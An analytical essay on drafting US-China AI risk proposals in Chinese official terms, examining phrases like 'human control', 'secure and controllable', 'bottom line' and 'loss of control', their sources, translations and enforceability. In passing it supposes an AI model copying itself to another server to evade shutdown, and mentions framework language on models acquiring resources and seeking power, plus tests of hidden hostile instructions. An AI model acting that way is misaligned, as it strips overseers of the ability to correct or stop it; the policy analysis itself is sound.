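# Writing AI risk proposals in the terms of Chinese official discourse

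## Why the wording of an AI risk proposal matters in Beijing

Researchers and former officials have proposed agreements for the United States and China to reduce the risks of artificial intelligence together. Western authors tend to write these proposals in the vocabulary of their own research field. Some supporters of an agreement advise using phrases that Beijing already applies to AI, such as "human control", "bottom line", "people-centered" and "AI for good". Their advice rests on the role in Chinese politics of the official formulation (tifa, 提法), a fixed phrase that party and state bodies have approved and that changes only by official decision. The choice of wording became a practical question in May 2026, when Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing and the Chinese side announced a government dialogue on AI. The two presidents met again in Washington in September and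 in Shenzhen on November 19.

Suppose a Western group sends both capitals this sentence: "Developers of frontier models will declare their training compute, and will pause training if they cannot show that a model is aligned and that the risk of loss of control is low." Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, and training compute is the amount of calculation used to build a model. Alignment is the research problem of making AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend. Loss of control (失控) means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. Jay Kimmel, a former US diplomat who now works on AI safety, cites a scenario with similar demands, called Plan A, which envisions compute declarations and a training pause by 2029.

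A Chinese official could easily repeat the term "loss of control". According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, it already appears in the AI Safety Governance Framework, whose second version was released in September 2025 by TC260, China's national cybersecurity standards committee. "Frontier" would be harder for an official to use. The Shanghai AI Laboratory used the word in the title of a risk framework in 2025, but that does not authorize diplomats to use it. The US definition also makes the word harder to accept. A US executive order of June 2026 defines a "covered frontier model" by a classified test, so if a proposal used that category, Beijing would have to accept a limit it cannot see.

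The official can replace "aligned" with terms that have far better backing. Xi called in July for AI that is "secure and controllable" (安全可控), and in November for AI that always stays under human control (人类控制). "Declare" and "pause" are the bigger problem because they involve transparency and restraint, which Kimmel notes China hesitates to offer even in traditional arms control. Both would need a decision from the leadership, however the proposal is worded.

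### How a phrase becomes official

In *Political Discourse, Debate, and Decisionmaking in the Chinese Communist Party*, a study for the RAND Corporation, Howard Wang (2025) describes how the party settles its wording. Leaders and their staffs argue in internal channels (neibu, 内部), where disagreement is allowed, and publish the outcome in open ones (gongkai, 公开), where disagreement is very rare. For a major document, the leadership picks a drafting team and gives it directions. The team researches and writes, other officials send in revisions, and a senior body, typically the Politburo, approves the result.

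Choosing the phrase can be a large part of the work. In 1986 a group working on political reform debated possible phrases for two days before agreeing on "building a socialist democracy", which then went into the next Party Congress report. In 2013 the leadership changed its description of the market's role in allocating resources from "fundamental" to "decisive", and party outlets explained why the new adjective meant a different policy.

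The phrase then spreads to lower levels. Party committees must hold study sessions, which regularly cover new formulations. Party rules require regulations and policy papers to be checked for consistency with the leadership's determinations. At some universities, propaganda editors check journal articles for inaccurate terms after the ordinary editor has finished. Officials also show their loyalty by repeating the phrase word for word, a practice called biaotai (表态, "declaring one's position").

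In AI policy, this chain is short. Zhuang Rongwen heads the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the main regulator of online content and algorithms, and is also a deputy head of the party's Propaganda Department, as Asia Society points out. TC260 issued its safety framework under the CAC's guidance. Companies that offer generative AI services must go through the CAC's filing system, so they have good reason to describe their safety work in the CAC's words.

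Phrases can also enter official discourse from the advisory reports that scholars at party institutions and military academies write. Wang thinks it very likely that Xi's 2016 phrase "world-class military" grew out of air force theorists' earlier talk of a "world-class air force". A foreign idea about AI could in principle enter the same way, since the foreign ministry relies on outside experts such as Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance. But new phrases have to fit the vocabulary that leaders and theorists inherit from their predecessors, according to The China Story's *Destiny's Mixed Metaphors*.

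Party institutions can treat even a close paraphrase of an official phrase as an error. In 2019 the newspaper of the Central Party School printed a student's question about why it is wrong to say that the party "transformed from a revolutionary party to a ruling party". A department director at the school answered that the Central Committee does not use this phrase, and that nobody should shorten the much longer correct one. Two former top leaders had used the short version. Michael Schoenhals's classic study *Doing Things with Words in Chinese Politics* (1992) calls such regulation of language "a form of power managed and manipulated by the state". Schoenhals also recorded a saying among officials that a formulation off by a millimetre puts the theory wrong by a thousand kilometres. Robert Barnett repeats the saying in an essay in China Heritage's *Watching China Watching*.

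Advocates of borrowed wording want to write proposals in phrases the leadership has already approved, because an official can repeat these without risk. Accepting a new phrase, even a harmless one, may look like taking a separate political line, so the official's safe course is to ask superiors or decline.

Even Xi could not get new wording adopted quickly. From 2014 he tried out phrases that put security on a par with economic development, but the party's propaganda outlets did not spread them widely, and the leadership's collective documents did not adopt "integrated approach to development and security" (统筹发展和安全) until 2020. Wang counts 40 uses of the phrase in Chinese newspapers in 2019, 655 in 2020 and 1,594 in 2021. That dispute concerned the party's first priority, so a technical term about AI might well be adopted faster. Wang's evidence also covers only how officials treat their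 own leaders' words. Applying it to a foreign draft is an inference, though a fairly natural one.

A drafter who wants to borrow a phrase needs to know how authoritative it is. Wang ranks party documents and newspapers. The ranks of the AI documents below are inferred from who issued them.

| Source, from most to least authoritative | Example | What it tells a drafter |
|---|---|---|
| Texts that the leadership adopts collectively: Party Congress reports, plenum communiqués, five-year plans | "Integrated approach to development and security" (2020) | The phrase is settled policy |
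| Speeches and reported remarks by Xi | AI always under human control (November 2026) | Officials can safely repeat it, but collective adoption may lag by years |
| *People's Daily* editorials, then its "commentator" articles | Explanations of new phrases after party meetings | The Central Committee approves of the view |
| Government initiatives and standards | Global AI Governance Initiative (2023); TC260's framework (2025) | Ministries or regulators work with the term |
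| Articles that officials sign with their own names | A party historian on the "Chinese Dream" (2015) | One influential opinion |
| Papers by scholars and laboratories | The Shanghai AI Laboratory's risk framework (2025) | Experts will understand the term; diplomats may not be free to use it |

Counting words does not help much in judging a term's importance. Wang warns against relying on how often a term appears in a single report, and a party newspaper has made the same complaint.

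English translations can also obscure official Chinese wording. On November 17, 2026, two Chinese ministries criticized a new American chip rule. Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) quotes the foreign ministry's spokesperson as saying that Washington had "overstretched the concept of national security" and abused export controls. Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) quotes the commerce ministry as saying that Washington had "generalized the concept of national security" and abused export controls. The commerce ministry's Chinese, printed in the Beijing newspaper 新京报 under the title *美国商务部发布限制远程获取先进半导体相关措施 商务部：坚决反对* (2026), reads 泛化国家安全概念，滥用出口管制. "Overstretch" and "generalize" are both ordinary renderings of 泛化, so the two ministries were very probably using one formula, which someone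 working only from the English could miss.

### Who has to agree to a text

No Chinese body can approve a text on AI on its own. The foreign ministry represents China in international AI talks and can frame broad principles, but Asia Society judges that it lacks the technical staff and the rank to direct the other bodies involved. These include the CAC, the National Development and Reform Commission (economic planning and computing infrastructure), the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (industrial policy and technical standards), the two security ministries and the military. The commerce ministry handles export controls and trade. Members of the Politburo Standing Committee rank above all these bodies. They include Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff, whose posts give him insight into the CAC's work, and Ding Xuexiang, who oversees science and technology.

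These bodies are concerned with different parts of a proposal. For example, the planners deal with clauses about computing power and the military with those about weapons. Apart from any diplomatic value, an approved phrase is useful because all these offices have already studied it.

Responsibility for AI is no less divided on the American side. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent leads the trade negotiations that gave rise to the AI dialogue. The State Department has an arms control bureau that can also claim the subject. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, in the Commerce Department, has the most expertise in testing models but no power to regulate them. The National Security Agency, the Energy Department and several White House offices also want a say. Diplomats and White House staff ran the earlier talks in Geneva in May 2024, and Asia Society blames that channel's collapse on the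 lack of technical bodies with real authority.

Washington now has its own official term too. The White House said in September 2026 that the two leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Chinese accounts of the November meeting, at least in English, still use "artificial intelligence". A proposal for both capitals therefore has to take account of two sets of preferred terms.

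The type of document a phrase appears in matters as much as who approved it. A readout is one government's account of a meeting, published without the other government's agreement on the wording. A fact sheet also usually comes from one government, but it lists results item by item. A joint statement is a single text that both governments negotiate and issue together. Beijing presented the AI dialogue as a formal outcome of the May summit, but Washington had issued no parallel statement by the time Asia Society published its analysis.

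At the Shenzhen meeting, Xi said that the two countries should guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control at all times, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) sets the Chinese version beside Bessent's statement that the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI [super intelligence] makes". Xi's line covers all AI and doesn't mention military decisions, so a drafter who cited it as Chinese consent to a rule for the armed forces would be attributing Bessent's account to Xi.

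### The suspicion of containment

Many Western safety requests are for China to slow something down or reveal something. The containment suspicion is the Chinese worry that Western AI safety proposals are meant to slow China's development. Kimmel thinks Beijing may see a proposal like Plan A as a covert way to contain its rise, and he reports that a recent opinion piece in Chinese state media accused the United States of conflating AI safety with a geopolitical blockade.

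Its main ground is American control over chips. On November 16, 2026, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department issued a rule restricting how Chinese companies rent computing power abroad. According to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*, American suppliers now need permission to sell advanced chips to data centers that let Chinese companies use large amounts of computing power. The threshold is roughly the power of 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips. Exports to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil also need licenses, and data centers must investigate who owns their customers. Xinhua reported the foreign ministry's complaint that Washington was "unjustifiably suppressing" China's high-tech industries.

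A safety researcher sees a request to "declare training compute" as a transparency measure, but a Chinese official may see it as a request for figures that would help the US government enforce its chip rules.

Beijing also has lesser grounds for suspicion. The US Commerce Department put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a leading research institute, on its trade blacklist in 2025. American laboratories also work closely with their government, which Asia Society believes strengthens Beijing's perception that the laboratories are becoming part of the national-security state. People in Washington are suspicious too, and easily hear a demand for American technology when Chinese researchers say they cannot assess a model's safety without access to it.

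A defender of the safety proposals can fairly answer that export controls and safety research are separate and have different authors. The Commerce Department presents the November rule as protection for sensitive technology, not as a safety measure. But Commerce wrote the rule at the direction of the National Security Council and the Treasury, and the Treasury's head also has a leading part in the AI dialogue. *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*, a Bloomberg report carried by The Straits Times on the eve of the summit, expected the hardware dispute to affect the first safety talks.

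### What borrowed wording is supposed to achieve

The case for drafting in Chinese official terms contains several claims, and they can fail separately.

One claim is that familiar wording makes a proposal easier to approve, and Wang's account supports this. If the claim is right, Chinese officials should answer a proposal in approved terms sooner, or at a lower level, than the same proposal in foreign terms. Wording can only help so much, though, because an official formulation stands for a policy that the leadership has already chosen. In the sample request, replacing "aligned" with "under human control" may avoid one round of approval. But the duty to pause training is in the operative clause, the part of a text that says who must do what, and it would still have to go to the top leadership.

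Advocates also hope that borrowed wording removes a sign of hostile intent, but the evidence for this is thinner. The Chinese complaints of November 2026 were about chips, licenses and trade with other countries, and nobody in either ministry objected to the vocabulary of safety research. A proper test would look at how Chinese officials and state media treat a reworded proposal while the chip controls stay in force. If they still call it a blockade, the wording was not the problem. Better wording will probably help with officials who are already inclined to talk and have little effect on the others.

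The most ambitious claim is that Beijing can be held to its own words. The party insists that its formulations are exact, even scientific, so a Chinese negotiator would find it awkward to disown one that Xi has used. But officials can repeat a formulation without acting on it. Party newspapers have complained for years about cadres who declare their support and then do nothing, and in 2018 a senior *People's Daily* editor called for resistance to such "false loyalty". Kimmel adds that an agreement means little if the two countries define its terms differently. Evidence for the claim would be a case in which a foreign government quoted a Chinese formulation back to Beijing and a Chinese ministry, regulator or company then began doing something new.

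## Human control, controllability, bottom lines and red lines

The Chinese terms that describe the dangers of AI or the limits on it vary between documents in what they require and of whom. Anyone who wants to hold Beijing to its own words has to know both for each document.

Most of the terms come from a few official texts. A state expert committee on AI governance issued the *Governance Principles for New Generation Artificial Intelligence* in June 2019 and the more detailed *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence* in September 2021. Xi put forward the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023. TC260 published the first version of its AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024 and the second a year later. On July 17, 2026, Xi gave the keynote speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. The expert committee ranks below both Xi and TC260, but its texts have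 some of the most usable detail.

| Term | Literal meaning | Early official use for AI | Highest-ranking use for AI | What it requires, and of whom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human control (人类控制) | Control by humankind | Ethical Norms (2021) | Xi's speeches (2026) | People must be able to refuse, leave and stop AI (2021); developers must keep AI under control (2023); "we" must do so (July 2026) |
| Secure and controllable (安全可控) | Safe or secure, and able to be controlled | State Council AI plan (2017), in a longer form; Governance Principles (2019) | Xi's remarks since 2018 | Depends on the kind of control meant |
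| Bottom line (底线) | The line at the bottom | Ethical Norms (2021) | Xi's speech (July 2026) | Those who manage AI must watch for risks and prepare for the worst |
| Red line (红线) | Red line | Absent from the main AI texts | Absent from the main AI texts | Nothing so far |
| Loss of control (失控) | Losing control | Framework 2.0 (2025); version 1.0 describes the danger in other words | Xi's speech (July 2026) | Developers test their models for it (2025) |

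### Human control

The Initiative brought human control into China's AI diplomacy in 2023, but the wording had appeared two years earlier in Article 3 of the Ethical Norms, which contains the whole phrase 确保人工智能始终处于人类控制之下, "ensure that AI is always under human control". Unlike the Initiative and Xi's speech, Article 3 also spells out what this involves. People must keep full power to make their own decisions. They have the right to choose whether to accept an AI service, and to break off an interaction with AI or stop an AI system at any time. The Norms apply to every person, company and agency that manages, develops, supplies or uses AI.

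Some of this is easy to check, such as whether a bank's customer can leave the chatbot and reach a clerk. The right to stop a system is harder to pin down because its holders are simply "humans" (人类), which could mean each user, the operator or a regulator. The difference matters a great deal if a model serves millions of people. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) points out in its translation, *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Released* (2021), that the Norms specify no enforcement and mention no punishments.

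Global Government Forum's *China unveils AI ethics code* (2021) reported that AI in China would remain "under meaningful human control". The Chinese phrase includes 始终 ("always") but no word for "meaningful". "Meaningful human control" is a term from the debate over autonomous weapons, where people have argued for years about how much a human must know and decide before a weapon fires. A reader of the English could easily suppose that China had taken a position in that debate.

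In the Initiative, the same sixteen characters appear in a sentence about developers (研发主体), under which developers should keep making AI easier to explain and predict, improve the truth and accuracy of data, keep AI under human control, and build technology that others can audit, supervise, trace and trust. The Initiative omits the rights to leave and to stop, but it places the duty on developers, who could build a stop mechanism. The duty is still only an appeal, since the whole list follows 我们倡议 ("we propose").

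The Initiative remains a standard text for Chinese diplomats. In November 2025, the Chinese government's *Contribution by China to the CSTD 2025-2026 priority theme* (2025) reproduced it for a United Nations commission on science and technology. But not every major document mentions human control. The English text of Xinhua's *China's Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the plan that China released at the July 2025 World AI Conference, omits it and lists "security and controllability" among its principles instead. The plan also calls for a system to test and assess AI risks, for sharing threat information, and for emergency response mechanisms. Two months later, Framework 2.0 used the human-control phrase again. Nothing suggests that policy changed in between, so a drafter shouldn't read much into a single omission.

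The party's collective texts outrank all of these. In July 2024 the Central Committee's Third Plenum adopted a long decision on reform that contains one short clause on AI safety, 建立人工智能安全监管制度 ("establish an AI safety supervision system"). The clause appears in a passage on public safety, near food and drug safety and biosecurity. It commits the state to building an oversight system but doesn't specify what the overseers should look for or mention human control.

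Two years later Xi used the human-control phrase himself. In *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (Xi 2026), he devoted the second of his four points at the Shanghai conference to safety, under the heading 强化风险意识，确保安全可控 ("strengthen risk-awareness and ensure that AI is secure and controllable"). These are the main phrases from that point, with the official English.

| Chinese | Official English | Difference |
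|---|---|---|
| 人工智能应当成为人类的可信工具 | "AI should be a trusted tool for humanity" | None of substance |
| 高度重视人工智能引发的各类内生和衍生风险 | "take seriously the various types of inherent and secondary risks" | 衍生 is closer to "derivative": risks that grow out of AI's use |
| 推动构建法律法规、技术监测、风险预警、应急响应体系 | "put in place laws and regulations, technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems" | 推动构建 is weaker: "promote the building of" |
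| 筑牢安全底线 | "strengthen the line of security" | The Chinese has "bottom line" |
| 防范滥用恶用 | "prevent abuses and malicious use" | None of substance |
| 确保人工智能始终处于人类控制之下 | "ensure that AI is always under human control" | Same wording as in 2021 and 2023 |
| 共同反对在人工智能领域泛化国家安全概念 | "jointly oppose overstretching the national security concept in the field of AI" | None of substance |

The Chinese sentence has no grammatical subject. It opens with 要, roughly "it is necessary to", and the translators added "we". Earlier in the speech Xi addresses "all countries", so the demand is probably meant for governments in general. The phrase gained a great deal of authority in the five years between the expert committee's version and Xi's, but it lost most of its content, including the specific rights. Xi's version also doesn't assign the duty to anyone in particular.

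China Central Television's report on the speech used the human-control phrase as its headline and left out what followed it in the passage. Xinhua's *Xi offers four observations on AI development, governance* (2026) put human control in the same sentence as the call to oppose overstretching national security, a complaint that Chinese ministries also make about American chip controls. A foreign negotiator who quotes the human-control phrase to a Chinese official should expect to hear the point about national security in reply.

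Xi may also mean something broader by human control than a safety researcher would. In DigiChina's forum on the speech, *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies discusses an essay that the party's top theory journal had published a day earlier. She argues that, if the essay is a guide, the party is leaning toward a definition that includes preserving human judgment, subjectivity and power. A system that obeyed every command to shut down could still fail to meet that definition, for example if officials let it make all their decisions.

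### The senses of "controllable"

可控 means "can be controlled". Unlike "human control", it doesn't specify who is in control, which may be why it suits so many policies. The State Council's 2017 plan for AI called for development that is safe, reliable and controllable, and Xi repeated the three adjectives to the Politburo in 2018. The Governance Principles then included 安全可控 among their eight principles. An English version from the Chinese Academy of Sciences (CAS) Institute of Automation (2019) uses the phrase "safety, reliability and controllability of AI".

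Foreign companies remember the phrase "secure and controllable" from earlier rules on bank technology. In 2014 China's banking regulator told banks to raise the share of their information technology that was "secure and controllable" to 75 percent by 2019. Foreign suppliers saw this as pressure to replace them with Chinese competitors, and the regulator suspended the rules the following year. Here, "controllable" means that no foreign government or company can cut off the technology or tamper with it.

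This concern with suppliers has carried over to AI. CSET also translated a Chinese standard for generative AI that covers more than 30 safety risks. The standard includes an assessment of supply chain security for the hardware that models run on, which was not in the October 2023 draft. It also has guidelines on how a model should answer questions about China's political system and history, a kind of control that has little to do with where a company gets its chips.

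Political control of content also extends to technical testing. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government-affiliated think tank, runs regular safety evaluations of Chinese models. It tested the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 with the company Ant Group and found that 6 percent of its reasoning processes touched on sensitive categories. *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026), an issue of Jeffrey Ding's translation newsletter ChinAI, reports that the testers called this a "new type of content security risk". The concern is with text the model produces before its final answer, which a filter on the answer alone could miss.

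The word also has a cybersecurity sense, which concerns whether outsiders can take control. CAICT's first tests in 2024 examined how well models withstood hostile instructions hidden in their input. It later reported that harmful output from one Chinese reasoning model of 2025 rose by 200 percent under attacks designed to provoke such output. Because harmful output can include political content, the results of such a test can mix concerns about political content with concerns about security.

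Controllability can also mean obedience, the sense closest to Western work on loss of control. The Ethical Norms put the rights to leave and stop an AI system under the heading 确保可控可信, "ensure controllability and trustworthiness". Article 12 lists controllability, transparency, explainability and reliability among the properties that developers should build into their systems.

A model can be controllable in some of these senses and not in others. Suppose a Chinese company runs its model on Chinese chips, protects it well against hackers and trains it to avoid forbidden political topics. If the model then copies itself to another server when an operator tries to shut it down, it is controllable in every sense except obedience. An American model that runs on American chips and discusses Chinese history freely, but always stops on command, would meet the obedience test and fail the ones for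 domestic hardware and political content. An agreement that requires "secure and controllable AI" wouldn't settle which company is in breach.

CAICT also applies "controllable" to the risk rather than the system. In July 2025 it graded 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu. It rated one "controllable risk" (apparently the best grade), three low risk, nine medium and two high. "Controllable risk" here means something close to "no significant risk found", though an American reader might take it to mean that the model has a known danger which someone has contained.

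The English version of Xi's speech uses "secure and controllable" for 安全可控, although 安全 can mean either safety or security. Later it uses "safe, secure and controllable" for 安全、可靠、可控, although 可靠 means "reliable". Someone reading only the English would conclude that Xi asked for security twice and did not ask for reliability.

### Bottom lines and red lines

A bottom line (底线) is the level below which things must not fall. Xi has urged officials in every field to practice bottom-line thinking (底线思维), which means preparing for the worst outcome while working for the best one. A planner who does this identifies the worst that could happen, decides what must survive it, and builds the safeguards in advance.

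The Ethical Norms applied bottom-line thinking to AI in 2021. Article 8 calls for strengthening it, along with awareness of risk, timely and systematic risk monitoring and assessment, early warning, and a better ability to deal with ethical risks. The article is in the chapter on management, which covers planning, regulation, technical standards, resource allocation and supervision. The duty therefore falls mainly on officials and managers, and a company that only sells a model could argue that the article does not address it.

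Weng Chunlu, a doctoral student at the Central Party School, tried in 2025 to work out what a bottom line for AI would involve in practice. His article compares an AI catastrophe to the Chernobyl nuclear accident. He argues that existing research covers how an accident unfolds and what damage it does, but neglects who caused it and how it affects the future. He is most concrete about prevention, proposing safety thresholds, worst-case planning, and redundancy and fault tolerance so that one failed component doesn't bring down the whole system. Nuclear and aviation engineers would recognize all of these measures. The article doesn't commit the government to anything, but it shows that a Chinese writer can start from the term "bottom line" and arrive quite directly at the engineering that Western safety researchers want.

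Translating 底线 as "bottom line" can mislead English readers. In everyday English "the bottom line" is the final result, originally the profit or loss at the foot of an account. Many American readers would read "Safety is the bottom line for AI" as a claim that safety matters most, or perhaps as a remark about cost. A Chinese official would understand a different policy, in which some minimum level of safety must hold and development is free to proceed above it. The English translation of Xi's speech avoids the problem by using "the line of security", but this loses the idea of a minimum. A bilingual draft could keep 底线 in Chinese and write "minimum safeguards that must hold in the worst case" in English.

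A red line (红线) is a limit that nobody may cross. In domestic policy, Chinese officials use the term for hard limits that bind those under their authority. The best known is the 1.8 billion mu (120 million hectares) of farmland that the country must keep. In diplomacy, they more often use it to warn another government to back off.

For AI, "red line" has much less official backing in China than its popularity abroad might suggest. It is absent from the Ethical Norms, the Initiative, the English text of the 2025 Action Plan and Xi's July speech. Scientists from both countries have used it for limits on AI behavior, and more than 200 prominent researchers and former heads of state signed a Call for AI Red Lines in 2025. Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group, writing in the DigiChina forum, thinks China's leaders now have more reason to show such audiences that they share their concerns. That may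 well be right, but when Xi did so in July, he used the terms "bottom line" and "loss of control".

"Bottom line" works best in a clause about something that must always be present, such as a tested way to shut a system down, and "red line" in a clause about something that must never happen, such as a system copying itself without permission. Neither can be tested without a threshold, and the CAICT evaluations show that thresholds are largely missing. CAICT sorts models into grades of risk, and for 2026 it planned to test five areas: the models' internal safety, development platforms, applications, AI used for security work, and infrastructure. None of the five has "bottom line" or "red line" in its name. ChinAI's account mentions no grade at which a company has to withhold a model, and most of the results are anonymous, so an outsider cannot tell whether the two high-risk models of July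 2025 stayed on the market.

### Loss of control in the two versions of the Framework

*Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), a bilingual publication of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), reports that Chinese writing on AI has not defined loss of control (失控). In general use, the term just means the opposite of control. Li Qiang, the military law scholar who wrote the entry, therefore built a definition from the AI Safety Governance Framework.

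TC260 released the first version of the Framework on September 9, 2024. SESEC's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024), an English edition from a European standards office in China, explains that the committee wrote it to implement the Global AI Governance Initiative. Version 1.0 already lists, among the ethical risks, the possibility that AI might acquire outside resources by itself, copy itself, become self-aware, seek power and compete with people for control. It treats this as a future prospect and places it last in a list that begins with social discrimination.

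Version 2.0 followed on September 15, 2025. *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management* (Lin, 2025), published in Science and Technology Daily, calls it a significant upgrade that officials drafted with research organizations and leading companies. Version 2.0 describes the danger in largely the same way as version 1.0, but adds that AI's intelligence may "leap" suddenly and beyond expectations. The larger change is in the response, which gains a fifth governance principle, 可信应用、防范失控, "trustworthy application and preventing loss of control". Under it, the Framework calls for strict prevention of uncontrolled risks that threaten humanity's survival and development, and repeats that AI must always stay under human control. The measures include technical safeguards, value alignment, continuous monitoring and emergency response.

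Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, see growing concern in the new version of the Framework about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models. The text supports their reading. But a standards committee's concern is not the same as the leadership's, and the Framework is guidance without penalties.

For developers, the most important line concerns testing, and its English and Chinese versions differ. The English in the Tsinghua CISS glossary reads "Developers will be required to conduct regular testing" to find out whether a model might pose a risk of loss of control. The Chinese reads 开发者定期进行测试, "developers regularly conduct tests", with no word for "must" or "required". Chinese policy documents often leave out such words even when compliance is expected, so the translators had some grounds for their choice. But an American negotiator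 who relied on the English would believe that China already required its companies to run these tests.

失控 also covers more than AI escaping human control. Framework 2.0 uses it for the spread of knowledge about nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons, which extremists could extract from a model. There, the model does what its user asks, but society loses control of dangerous knowledge. A 2025 white paper on AI agents, quoted in the glossary, uses the word for an agent that leaves its intended course because its objective is badly matched or resources are mismanaged. For a proposal on "preventing 失控", one delegation could therefore send weapons experts and the other alignment researchers.

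Under Li's own definition, a system is out of control if it fails to pursue the objectives people intended, or if people cannot effectively oversee it and intervene. The first condition is close to what Western researchers mean by misalignment, and it covers many minor failures. For example, researchers at Peking University found that a short question about the distance between two paths in a tree could send DeepSeek R1 into reasoning that never ended. Nobody intended that, so it meets the first condition, even though the user could presumably stop it by closing the window. Only the second condition matches the danger that Framework 2.0 describes.

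Li suggests that international law could help to measure control. Courts have used two tests to decide when a state is responsible for an armed group's actions. "Overall control" means that the state supports the group and helps to organize, coordinate or plan its operations. "Effective control" requires proof that the state directly ordered the particular act. If a company trains an AI agent and plans its work, it would probably have overall control of the agent even when the agent takes an unexpected step. Under the stricter test, the company would not control any step that nobody ordered, which includes nearly every step an agent takes when working alone. The phrase "always under human control" leaves unclear which test applies.

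Xi's speech gave the term much more authority. Near the end he said that the faster AI advances, the more promptly countries need to improve their measures to prevent loss of control (防范失控). Arcesati calls this his first known mention of loss of control specific to AI; in January he had raised the subject at a Politburo study session on future technologies in general. She doubts that it shows concern about alignment as the international safety community understands it, though his distinction between "inherent" and "secondary" risks may hint at worry about flaws in the models themselves. A simpler explanation is that his speechwriters borrowed from TC260, because Framework 2.0 sorts risks under headings that include the same two words, 内生 and 衍生. If so, the wording is better evidence of the Framework's influence at the top than of Xi's own fears.

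### Which terms can carry an obligation

An obligation needs someone who must act, a specific action, and a way for others to check whether it was done. "Secure and controllable" is the weakest candidate by this standard. A government could meet it by replacing foreign chips or tightening censorship, and claim in good faith to have kept its promise. The phrase belongs in a preamble, where its breadth does little harm.

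"Human control" can convey more, but only if the drafter restores what the later texts dropped. Xi's version carries authority, the Initiative identifies developers as the people responsible, and the Ethical Norms include something inspectors could test, which is whether people can stop the system at any time. Read strictly, "always" makes any brief failure a violation. No government will accept that, so in practice everyone will read the word loosely. A clause specifying who can stop which systems, and how quickly, would be more useful than the absolute promise.

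"Bottom line" and "red line" are only as precise as the minimum safeguard or forbidden act they refer to. Either can be defined exactly, and Chinese officials know how to enforce numerical limits when the leadership cares about them. "Bottom line" is currently the safer term to use with officials because Xi has used it for AI. A drafter who prefers "red line" should expect to explain the term and to show that it binds both countries and is not just a warning to one of them.

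"Loss of control" is the most promising of the five. Framework 2.0 connects it with behavior that can be tested for, such as a model acquiring outside resources or copying itself, and says developers should do the testing. Seeking power is harder to define, but Chinese evaluators have tried. ChinAI's *Abandoned?*, a review of what became of three Chinese safety benchmarks, reports that CAICT's first benchmark of April 2024 had a category called "Appeal for power". Self-awareness has no accepted test, so a drafter would do better to leave it out.

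Even here, the official wording is too vague to work as a clause in an agreement. The Framework line on testing, as the glossary quotes it, doesn't specify how often "regularly" is, which result counts as a failure, who sees the results or what the developer must do next. If an agreement copied that line, a company could run one easy test a year, keep the result to itself, release the model whatever the result and still comply.

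## People-centered AI, AI for good and the positions attached to them

Chinese officials also have approved terms for what AI should achieve. The main ones are "people-centered" (以人为本), "AI for good" (智能向善), "AI for all" (普惠) and AI as an "international public good" (国际公共产品). None of them creates a specific obligation, so in an agreement they would go into the preamble. Beijing uses each term to support its own policies, some of which conflict with American ones, so the terms are harder to borrow than they look, even though their literal meaning is uncontroversial.

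### What each term supports

The phrase 以人为本, literally "taking people as the root", occurs in the *Guanzi*, an ancient text on statecraft. The party took it up in 2003 under Hu Jintao, Xi's predecessor, to correct policies that had pursued growth at the expense of welfare. The Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 opens its list of proposals with this phrase and sets humanity's common well-being as the goal. English readers can easily confuse it with Xi's own slogan for economic policy, 以人民为中心, which official translators also render as "people-centered". In Xi's slogan, 人民 means "the people" as a political body, while the 人 in the AI phrase can mean any human being.

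智能向善 means roughly "intelligence directed toward good". The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, has held AI for Good summits since 2017, and the English phrase did not come from Beijing. In the Initiative, 智能向善 introduces a passage that asks countries to follow international law, keep AI out of the hands of terrorists and organized criminals, and act prudently with military AI. Of the four terms, it is the closest to safety. In July 2026 Xi used a slightly different phrase, 向上向善, which the official English renders as "for the positive and for good". A drafter who wants to invoke Xi's authority should use 向上向善 in the Chinese text. In English, "for good" works for either phrase.

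普惠 means "benefiting everyone". Chinese readers know it from 普惠金融, "inclusive finance", a policy of extending credit to farmers and small businesses. For AI, it mainly concerns access. Xi asked in his speech how countries could achieve 普惠 while the divide between them keeps widening, and his translators rendered the term as "AI for all". The National Development and Reform Commission and other departments issued a cooperation plan on the same day. According to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026), the plan's measures include more high-quality data, better access to computing power and more open-source development.

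The English versions of "public good" show how translation can strengthen a claim. In April 2025 Xi told the Politburo that AI "can be an international public good that benefits humanity" (可以是造福人类的国际公共产品), according to the text in Guiyang Evening News (2025). Three months later China released its *Global AI Governance Action Plan*, and the official English version (Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025) calls AI "an international public good" without qualification. Two newsletters translated the same sentence more cautiously. Sinocism has "can also serve as" and Geopolitechs (2025) has "a potential international public good". The plan's Chinese text therefore very probably kept the qualification, and the official translators dropped it.

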